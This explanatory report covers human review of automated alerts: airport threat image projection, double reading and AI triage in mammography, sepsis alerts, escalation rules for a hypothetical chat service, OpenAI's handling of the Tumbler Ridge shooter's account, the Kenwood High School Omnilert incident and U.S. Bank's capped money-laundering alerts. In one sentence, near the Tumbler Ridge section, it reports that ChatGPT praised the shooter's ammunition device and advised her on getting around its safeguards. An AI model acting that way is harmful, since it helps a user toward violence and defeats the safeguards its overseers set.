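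Reviewers who get feedback only on the cases they escalate learn to avoid false alarms but learn little about what they miss. To correct this, whenever a user turns out to be dangerous, an organisation has to look up who dismissed any earlier alert about that user. It also has to use this information to train reviewers rather than punish them, or they will protect themselves by escalating everything.

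### Airport screening's fictional threats

Real bombs in hand luggage are so rare that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals whether the threat was fictional, and if it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If the screener clears a bag with an inserted threat, the system records a miss. The inserted images serve as seeded test alerts. They also mean that screeners see threats more often, which should make them less likely to overlook one.

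Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, with 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected threats. The system added a threat to 2.9% of bags. Some images are much harder than others, so a screener with few tests may score well by luck. Buser and colleagues measured this with reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them. If a set of tests has reliability r, then:

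reliability with k times as many tests = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the tests were hard enough. By the formula, 200 tests would give 0.82 and 400 would give 0.90. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

Scores rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. As more screeners approached full marks, the tests became less useful for distinguishing between them. By the last six months it took 189 tests to reach 0.7. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener had done.

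The airport also ran about 1,200 covert tests in which it sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding the real item, so the scores are a useful measure. But screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real bombs.

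One reason may be that some fictional threats look fake. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at a different angle from everything around it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from an airport to 83 screeners. About one image in six looked artificial. Threats at odd angles were easier to spot, but the effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without these threats, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

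A chat service could build something similar. If 2% of its alerts were seeded, a reviewer who reads 60 a day would get just over one test a day and need about four months to complete 100. Since the reviewer now sees only one true alert every two days, the tests would more than triple the number of dangerous cases they read. Several details would need care:

- Each fictional user needs a believable history, and staff have to replace the cases regularly. Otherwise reviewers will learn to recognise test accounts, which is a different skill from recognising attackers.
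- Some tests should be harmless. The airport's system recorded only finds and misses, so Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. A seeded crime novelist would.
- The system has to intercept a test as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, so that nobody reports a fictional attacker to the police.

Someone also has to use the results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some American airports had failed to submit required data from 2009 to 2014 on whether officers identified prohibited items. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration said they didn't systematically look for national trends in the data. The agency has since acted on GAO's recommendation to collect complete data.

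### Why two readers are not twice as safe

EU law will require two people to confirm some biometric matches, and many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The effect of a second reviewer depends first on how the organisation combines the two verdicts. The table shows an average day at the invented service, where each reviewer recognises 80% of true alerts and wrongly escalates 5% of false ones, assuming the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

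| Rule | Dangerous accounts escalated, out of 9 | Harmless accounts escalated, out of 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |
| Escalate if either reviewer says so | 8.6 | about 98 | 8% |
| Escalate only if both agree | 5.8 | 2.5 | 70% |

Escalating an alert when either of two reviewers votes to do so leads to fewer missed cases but more false alarms than relying on one reviewer, and requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. A service might let either vote send a case to an internal investigator but require agreement before it calls the police.

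In practice, reviewers' mistakes are correlated. In Danish breast screening, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers, and two readers with an arbitrator for disagreements caught 73.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. Roughly doubling the reading therefore cut the number of missed cancers by only 28%. If the second reader had been as good as the first, their mistakes had been independent, and every flag had counted, the pair would have caught about 87%. Arbitrators probably account for part of the shortfall, because they sometimes overrule a correct flag.

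Reviewers who share information and training can make the same mistakes. Two chat reviewers who get the same case summary will both miss a message that it leaves out, and if the same trainer taught them, neither may know the slang an attacker uses.

A second reviewer who knows the first verdict can also copy it. The EDPS contrasts this sequential arrangement with a parallel one, in which two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. If the invented service escalates an alert when either reviewer votes to, but the second copies the first in half the cases, the pair catches 88% of true alerts instead of 96%.

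Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second doesn't help if both become less careful because each expects the other to check. If each reviewer's sensitivity dropped from 80% to 55%, the pair would catch just under 80% of real problems, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer, and would cost twice as much.

An organisation can make the second reading more independent by hiding the first verdict and choosing a second reader with a different background. It can also test for copying by including some cases with a deliberately wrong first verdict. The effort can be worthwhile because one reader may catch what the other misses. In 21 of the 69 cancers that Norwegian screening caught despite an AI score below 10, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the case.

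Software can be one of the readers, and its mistakes may differ more from a radiologist's than a second radiologist's would. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI detected about 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists in that study didn't know the AI's results, and that a mammogram with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

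### Letting software decide how much reading a case gets

Two readings for every case is expensive when most cases are harmless. In the Swedish trial, the women without AI had the usual two readings, while the AI score determined how many readings the others had:

| AI score | Human reading |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist, with the AI's marks available at the end |
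| 10 | Two radiologists, with the marks available at the end |
| The riskiest 1% | Two radiologists, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |
| No score because the software failed | The usual two readings |

The last row is a good rule for any alert system because it means a software fault leads to more human attention.

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248) than in the group without AI (109,692). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

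The difference in cancers found between screenings is less certain. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women (about 82 cases), and the other group had 1.76 (about 93). That is 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly succeeded.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the 76 probably wouldn't have surfaced in that time. Finding them may have allowed earlier treatment, or some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that the additional invasive cancers were mostly small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and that AI didn't increase detection of the least aggressive early growths. This makes early detection the likelier explanation for many of them, but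 two years is too short to settle the question.

The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. The trial tested the scores, marks and second readings together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from each. It also used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, in a country that recalls few women.

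### When software closes alerts without a person

The Swedish design still gave every mammogram to at least one radiologist. It is a further step to let software close the lowest-risk cases alone. The Norwegian data show what this could cost. The sample contained far more cancers than normal screening, but the shares within each column are still informative:

| If software closed scores of | Healthy examinations nobody would read | Cancers that radiologists had caught and would now miss |
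|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3 of 949 (0.3%) |
| 1 to 5 | 58% | 15 of 949 (1.6%) |
| 1 to 7 | 73% | 26 of 949 (2.7%) |

The trade-off in the first row looks good, especially if radiologists spend the saved time on riskier cases. Missed cancers rise quickly in the later rows, and somebody has to decide how many are acceptable for the time saved.

Suppose the invented service puts a second AI model between its detector and its reviewers, and the model closes 60% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones. Reviewers would read about 409 alerts a day instead of 1,009, which saves 60 hours. But every five or six days the model would close an alert about a dangerous account, and no person would know. If the service uses all the saved time to cut staff, it will catch slightly fewer dangerous accounts than before. If it spends some of that time on second readings of the worst alerts, as in Sweden,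 it could catch more.

The usual safeguard is to have people read a sample of the closed alerts. At the invented service, only about one closed alert in 3,300 would involve a dangerous account. Reviewers who read 100 closed alerts a day and recognise 80% of the dangerous accounts would find one about every six weeks. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch individual mistakes, but it can reveal a serious fault. If an update caused the model to close 30% of the alerts about dangerous accounts, the same reviewers would find one about every three days.

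The EDPS adds that sampling happens after the decision, when harm may already have occurred, and that it doesn't protect people outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software is unsure, and checking that the sample covers different groups of people. This approach can also miss errors the software makes with confidence, so part of the sample should be random.

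### Sepsis alerts and the speed of the response

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill within hours, so clinicians need to act quickly on a correct alert. TREWS, an early-warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, asked clinicians to confirm or dismiss its alerts. A 2022 study by Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all flagged by the system before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients (about 19% in relative terms), after adjustment for how ill they were.

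This is limited evidence for the alert itself, because every patient in the comparison had one. The study compares quick confirmation with slow or absent confirmation, without assigning patients to either at random. Patients with textbook symptoms may get a quick confirmation and also be easier to treat, and a ward with too few nurses may be slow both to answer alerts and to provide other care. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that the hospitals recorded.

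Randomised trials avoid this problem. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested a sepsis alert on 598 patients in an American emergency department. The alert went to a pharmacist as well as to the clinicians. Patients in the alert group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

A much larger trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in December 2024, covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched on their alerts in random order, and before each ward's turn the computer recorded its alerts without showing them to anyone. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower when staff could see the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The detector was a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, so hospitals may not need a sophisticated model to benefit, as long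 as staff respond to alerts in time.

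## From review to action: escalation, time limits and handover

Hospital staff who see a sepsis alert can start treatment themselves. A chat reviewer who spots a threat can ban the user, but someone else may have to decide whether to call the police, and officers who have never seen the conversation then have to act on it. A case can go wrong at either handover. In June 2025, OpenAI reviewed and banned the account of a user who went on to commit a mass shooting in Canada, but it didn't inform the police. In October 2025, school officials in Maryland correctly cancelled an alert about a gun, but armed police still came.

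### What an escalation rule has to settle

An escalation rule sets out when staff must pass a case on and what happens next. The invented chat service might adopt this one:

- Criterion for action: staff refer a user to the police if the conversation gives good reason to believe that the user intends to hurt someone, even without a date or a named victim.
- Who may decide: two investigators who agree can make the referral, and a manager can overrule them only in writing.
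- Time allowed: a reviewer opens the most serious alerts within 30 minutes, and the investigators decide within four hours.
- If nobody answers: after 30 minutes the alert goes to a second reviewer, and then to a duty manager.
- Cancellation: if someone withdraws an alert or a referral, everyone who received it gets the withdrawal and has to confirm it.

A criterion can be a strict checklist or leave room for judgement. A checklist that requires a target, a weapon and a date is easy to apply consistently, but it excludes a user who mentions only two of the three. A looser criterion would include that user, but investigators would disagree more often.

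Each extra approval step adds a point at which a genuine case can be stopped. If a manager had to approve every referral and approved 80% of the correct ones, the share of dangerous accounts that the service reports would fall from 72% to 58%.

The time limit should start when the system raises the alert, not when someone opens it. Otherwise a case could wait in the queue for three days and still meet a four-hour limit.

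### When nobody answers

In some systems, the safest default is to act when nobody responds to an alert. A nuclear reactor's protection system compares measurements such as coolant pressure with fixed limits. When readings from enough sensors pass a limit, the system shuts the reactor down without waiting for anyone. Engineers call this a trip. In many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods that stop the chain reaction, so the rods also drop if the power fails. An unnecessary trip reduces the operator's output and may strain equipment, but staff can restart the reactor, whereas a missed trip could damage the core.

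A police call is much harder to take back, because officers may draw their guns or arrest someone before anyone corrects the mistake. The alerts are also far less reliable than a set of pressure sensors. If the invented service automatically called the police about every alert that nobody answered, it would report about 111 harmless users for each dangerous one.

The right default depends on how often the alerts are correct, how easily someone can reverse the action and how much harm a delay could do.

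| Action | Harm if the alert is wrong | Reasonable default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a reactor | Lost output until it restarts | Shut it down |
| Hold a bank payment | A late payment | Hold it for a fixed time |
| Pause a chat account | A harmless user loses access for a while | Pause it and keep looking for a reviewer |
| Send armed police to a person | Fear, arrest, injury or death | Don't send them, but pass the alert to the next person on call |

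Passing the alert on works well if several people are really available. If each of three people has a 90% chance of answering, independently of the others, all three will miss only one alert in 1,000. On a public holiday their absences are unlikely to be independent, so the service needs a proper rota. It should also count the alerts that time out, because if the default is to do nothing, a staff shortage can go unnoticed for months.

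### What OpenAI acknowledges about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

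OpenAI had reviewed her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. According to a letter of 26 February from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human review to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account in June 2025 but didn't refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

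On this account, the detector raised a true alert and people read it, so a more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped. The problem was either the criterion for calling the police or the way OpenAI applied it. An attack eight months away is hardly imminent in the ordinary sense, so staff could have applied the criterion correctly and still not called.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since changed its referral process. Mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts had helped to refine the criteria, which no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new process, the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police and regular checks of the automated detectors' thresholds.

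OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is hard to evaluate, because the company made it after learning what the user did. OpenAI said it had been changing the process for "several months", which suggests that some changes came before the attack. When a company loosens its criteria, it should also review serious cases it decided under the old ones. The letter doesn't mention such a review. Reviewing every old ban could be expensive, but a company could start with the bans for planning violence.

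The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. Although OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, it discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary promised to improve the detection system. A ban can make someone harder to watch if they return under another name, so an escalation rule for violent threats should cover what staff do after the ban.

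OpenAI's April 2026 description of its process still includes the word "imminent" in the test for notifying the police, although the company says its criteria are flexible. Reviewers can send a case for deeper investigation on less evidence, if it shows signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm".

OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately once it has found an offence that deserves a ban, but it gives no time limit for the review or the police referral. It also doesn't say which role makes the final decision or what happens if the person in that role is unavailable. The company may have internal rules on all of this.

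### What the lawsuits allege

The plaintiffs give a different account of the June 2025 decision. They allege that two of OpenAI's reviewers considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat to others and advised the company to alert Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). They also allege that company leaders vetoed the recommendation, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision (Claims Journal, 2026). Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision.

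Both sides agree that the software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned the user without calling the police. They disagree about who made the decision. The reviewers' own views are less clear, because O'Leary gave the company's conclusion and didn't say whether any of them dissented. Even if Kwon is right about Lehane, someone else could have overruled the reviewers.

The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If the reviewers found no credible threat, OpenAI needed better criteria or better judgement. If they recommended a call and executives refused, looser criteria might not have helped, and the company needed a rule limiting who can block a referral and on what grounds.

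The number of lawsuits over the shooting grew during 2026, reaching 41 by mid-November. In April, OpenAI responded to the suits by telling NPR that it had already strengthened its safeguards (Michigan Public, 2026). On 2 September, people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints, accusing executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). B.C.'s premier, David Eby, said these suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit later in September.

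Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a legal duty to act on its reviewers' warnings. According to McIntyre, Stacey relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and says ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar and other users. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that it had no duty to warn the police. It also argued that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games.

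The comparison with therapists only partly helps the plaintiffs. A therapist knows the patient, usually meets them in person and treats a limited number of people, while a chat reviewer may have a few pages of text from a stranger. But a company can't easily argue that it knew nothing if it had someone read those pages and then decided to ban the user.

OpenAI has also tried to move the cases to B.C., arguing that they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California.

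On 3 December 2026, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI had fought to keep the logs secret and that the B.C. government had opposed this. Corley did not rule on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove their allegations.

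The logs may show how alarming the conversations were before the ban. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and advised her on how to get around its safeguards. The dates of the conversations are crucial for judging the June 2025 review, because the reviewers couldn't have seen anything she wrote later on the second account. The logs alone won't show who overruled whom, if anyone did, so establishing that will take internal messages or testimony.

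### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, Taki Allen, was eating crisps. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert, a detector that looks for guns, and it raised an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

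| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students say officers drew their guns, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026.

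According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff had already looked at the alert and forwarded it. School officials reviewed the alert quickly and correctly, but the principal still acted on the original alert 11 minutes later.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. In the investigation, the principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police. By then, officers had cleared the school grounds.

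Under the district's rules, only its safety officials could validate or cancel an alert. Other staff received copies "for awareness purposes". Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. A frightening picture of an apparent gun looks like a call to act, so the district was relying on every recipient to remember the rule.

More recipients also mean more chances for a cancellation to fail. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police. A district with 3,000 cancelled alerts should expect four or five mistaken calls if each alert goes to 15 people, and about one if each goes to three. But a principal in the building may need to act quickly if the gun is real. The district could send principals an alert only after someone has validated it, or phone them if the reviewers need help from someone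 in the building.

The alert also changed as people passed it on. It began as an unconfirmed automated detection, which trained staff rejected. By the time it reached the first officer, it was a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer given that description would be more afraid than the evidence justified. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

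The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year and have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. Training seems the weakest of these measures. Officials said they had trained principals before introducing the software, but investigators couldn't verify this because the officials had no attendance logs.

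A stronger design would keep one live record for each alert and show its current status across the picture, even when someone zooms in. Forwarded copies would link to that record. But a screenshot, which the students say the principal sent, still wouldn't update. On its *Omnilert* page, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, therefore recommends a further check at police dispatch. Dispatch systems would log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers would confirm an alert's status before sending officers. Officers would also learn that the call came from an AI alert, and overriding a cancellation would require the agreement of designated reviewers.

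After the incident, the district told administrators with concerns to contact one of two senior officials directly, but it didn't say publicly what they should do if neither answered. That could matter at 7.17 in the evening, especially since this principal had already tried to reach safety staff.

A false alarm in Hawaii in 2018 shows why organisations should practise cancelling alerts as well as sending them. The state's emergency agency texted most mobile phones in Hawaii to warn of an incoming ballistic missile, and took 38 minutes to issue an official retraction. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that officials were uncertain how to retract the alert. In response to the DHS Office of Inspector General's report *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)*, the federal office responsible for the alert network agreed to add requirements for critical functions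 and training to its agreements with local authorities.

### How much evidence should a police call need?

The families' argument for calling the police sooner is strong even on the facts OpenAI acknowledges. The company was worried enough to ban Van Rootselaar, but the ban did not restrict her access to guns. B.C.'s lawyers argue that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, could have prevented the attack. That depends on what officers could have learned and done in the eight months between the ban and the attack.

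A simple model includes that uncertainty. An organisation that wants to minimise expected harm should call the police when:

chance of an attack × chance that the police prevent it × harm of the attack > chance of no attack × harm of a mistaken call

Suppose an attack is 100 times as bad as a mistaken police visit. If the police would prevent every attack they hear about, a 1% chance of an attack is enough to justify a call. If they would prevent only one in five, the chance has to be almost 5%.

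At the invented service, requiring two reviewers to agree before calling the police leads to calls about 5.8 dangerous users and 2.5 harmless ones a day. Letting either reviewer call alone would produce many more calls. A smaller change would be to have only one reviewer decide each case, which would add calls about roughly 1.4 dangerous users and 47.5 harmless ones a day. About 3% of the additional calls would concern someone dangerous, which is enough to justify the change if the police can prevent every attack, but not if they can prevent only one in five.

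A school shooting probably does much more than 100 times the harm of a mistaken visit. If it does 1,000 times the harm, the additional calls would be worthwhile even if the police prevented only one attack in five. But many dangerous users are planning something less deadly, and a mistaken visit can end in a death. The model doesn't determine how to weigh these harms, and the people most likely to face armed officers may reasonably weigh them differently than an executive would.

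Under the same model, requiring an attack to be imminent before telling anyone is a poor rule, although imminence is a good reason to hurry. More notice gives the police more time to interview someone or find out whether they have weapons, so a credible plan for next year may be a better case for a call than a vague threat for tonight. The best argument for requiring imminence is that people's intentions change, and many who talk about violence months ahead will never attempt it.

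Calling the police earlier can also harm users' privacy. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to protect hundreds of millions of users while looking for threats. If a service with 500 million users wrongly reported one in a million each year, it would send the police private conversations from 500 harmless people. Others, including people who want help to avoid acting on violent thoughts, might stop telling a chatbot about them. A human reviewer has already seen the conversation, but a referral can put it in a police file that the company can't delete.

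The Kenwood students' lawyers worry most about what happens when the police arrive. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says Black and Brown children already face criminalisation and wrongful targeting, and that police responses to AI alerts can make this worse. It argues that an AI alert alone should never justify a stop or search, and that officers need individual grounds for suspecting each person. All four Kenwood students are Black. The inspector general found no bias in the alert and said the software doesn't use race, but Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. Software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about one racial group than another, so checking for bias requires comparing error rates between groups.

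Police time is limited too. With one reviewer deciding, the invented service would report about 57 people a day. If two officers each spent two hours on every report, that would take about 230 hours of police time a day, most of it spent on harmless people. Officers who kept finding nothing would probably start giving the referrals low priority, much as reviewers learn to dismiss alerts.

A court ruling that companies have a duty to warn could lead them to report too many people. If a company risks a large judgment for every attack it fails to report but pays nothing for a mistaken report, it saves money by reporting almost everyone. US banks already file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, which are of doubtful use to the police. A duty that applied only after a trained reviewer had found a credible threat would limit this incentive, but it could also tempt companies to review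 less to avoid making such a finding.

Baltimore County could have avoided its mistake by ensuring that the cancellation reached the principal and the dispatcher, without making the detector less sensitive. Sensitivity matters because the same product has also been accused of missing a gun. Matthews reports that a student injured in a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun before he fired.

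Chat services would probably do best to require less evidence for a deeper investigation and to stop requiring that a threat be imminent before they contact the police, as long as two people still have to agree that it is credible. The referral should include the surrounding conversation, the chatbot's replies, what the investigators don't know, and a phone number that someone will answer. An officer can then start with a phone call or a visit to ask questions, and keep an armed response for cases where the evidence calls for it.

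## Who answers for the decision inside an organisation

If two people must agree before a service calls the police, it is clear who decided each case. But other people set the two reviewers' daily caseload and the score at which the detector raises an alert, often months earlier, and their names rarely appear in the case file. Even the decision on a single case can be hard to trace, as the dispute over OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account shows.

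One of the fullest public records of these earlier decisions comes from U.S. Bank, which for years limited its money laundering alerts to fit its staffing. In 2020 the US Treasury fined one of the bank's executives for it.

### What each person can change

At the invented chat service, the 17 reviewers together dismiss an average of 1.8 dangerous accounts a day. If the person in charge of the threshold moves it from the middle setting to the high one, the detector misses two more dangerous accounts a day, 1.6 of which the reviewers would have caught. That one change does almost as much damage as all the reviewers' mistakes combined. Yet every dismissed alert has a reviewer's name on it, while nobody is named for the accounts the detector never flagged.

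| Role | What they can change | What they can fairly be blamed for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The verdict on one alert | Dismissing an alert unread when there was time to read it |
| Queue manager | Shifts, quotas and the order of cases | Setting a quota that careful reviewers can't meet, or hiding a backlog |
| Threshold owner | Which events raise an alert | Keeping a setting without finding out what it misses |
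| Compliance or safety officer | Criteria, training and testing | Not testing, or not telling superiors about bad results |
| Senior executive | Budget, headcount and priorities | Refusing resources after a clear warning, or keeping the warning from the board |
| Internal auditor | Nothing directly, but they can test everything and report on it | Accepting other people's word that a control works |
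| Board | Who the executives are and how much risk to accept | Failing to ask obvious questions |

Small organisations often give one person several of these roles. That can be a problem if the threshold owner also manages the queue, because raising the threshold is the easiest way to shorten the queue.

A compliance officer can calculate that the alert queue needs 17 reviewers, but someone else usually approves the salaries. Once the officer has requested that number in writing, most of the responsibility passes to whoever turns the request down. The officer may still have to repeat the warning or take it to the board.

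### The three lines model and its critics

Many large companies, and most big banks, organise these roles using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promoted it in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020. The first line runs the process and manages its risks. The second line sets rules for the first and monitors whether it follows them. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and answers to the board. At a chat service, the reviewers and their queue manager could be the first line, and a safety team that writes the escalation criteria and tests the threshold could be the second.

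The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after the Libor rate-rigging scandal, concluded in 2013 that the three lines model had given banks a false sense of security and blurred responsibility, and that risk and compliance staff had lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. In a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto made similar criticisms and proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line.

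These banks may have staffed the second line badly, and any structure fails if nobody listens to the people in it, but alert review creates a problem that better staffing doesn't solve. Banks often place their alert investigators in the compliance department, which is normally the second line, so the department runs the process it should be monitoring and pays for it from its own budget. If it also controls the threshold, it can cut its own workload without asking anyone, and internal audit may be the only independent check left inside the bank.

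### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the part of the US Treasury that enforces rules against money laundering. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank used a commercial program called Searchspace to monitor transactions. From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set the program to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It ran 22 rules to look for suspicious patterns and capped the six that produced the most alerts.

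Another setting stopped these rules from raising a new alert on an account within 90 days of the last one, however suspicious the account looked. In 2013, a limited review of three rules found that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth pursuing.

The caps let the bank employ fewer people. As late as 2012 it had only 30 investigators for more than $340 billion in assets. Human resources and compliance staff complained that competitors paid investigators more and were hiring them away. One employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts the team worked on depended increasingly on staffing alone, and called this "a risk item."

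The bank knew roughly how much suspicious activity it was missing, because from 2007 its staff ran below-threshold tests on transactions just under the alert limits. According to FinCEN's 2020 assessment of the executive Michael LaFontaine, between 30% and 80% of the sampled items led to suspicious activity reports. The 2018 document gives an average of 50% for the year to November 2011. These results were a strong reason to lower the threshold, and some employees wanted to do so, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 instead.

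In December 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator could easily argue the tests should lead the bank to work more alerts. The anti-money-laundering officer also projected that alerts would rise by 47% and law enforcement inquiries by 123%, and described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". In April 2010 the officer asked to discuss hiring more people. The chief compliance officer instead fitted the monitoring to the bank's existing staff.

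An outside check might have exposed the problem. In 2010 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's federal regulator, found that the person who had validated Searchspace wasn't independent, and recommended an independent validation. The manager who ran the program then wrote the validation reports and asked a colleague to sign them. The manager assured the colleague that signing didn't mean validating anything, and added that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

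The bank later reviewed several six-month periods and, because of the suppressed alerts, filed 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN believes a review of the remaining years would have found many more. It set the bank's penalty at $185 million.

### The case against Michael LaFontaine

LaFontaine had been U.S. Bank's chief operational risk officer. When FinCEN announced his $450,000 penalty, it said two subordinates had told him the system was inadequate because of the caps. According to the 2020 assessment, they were successive anti-money-laundering officers. The OCC had also warned the bank several times that tying its monitoring to staff numbers could lead to enforcement action.

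He was senior enough to take the problem to the chief executive, but the 2020 assessment says he didn't raise it when they met. The 2018 document describes a similar omission without naming anyone. In 2013, staff prepared slides for the chief executive that listed "alert caps" among the programme's weaknesses and mentioned possible fines. The chief compliance officer removed the references to caps and added good news about the programme.

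People below the executives also had trouble getting accurate information. When the bank hired new anti-money-laundering officials in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them. That December, the new anti-money-laundering officer emailed the chief compliance officer about a different problem, the bank's failure to monitor some money transfers properly. The chief compliance officer dismissed the concern and rebuked the officer for putting it in an email. The email may have been unwelcome because a written warning makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance later.

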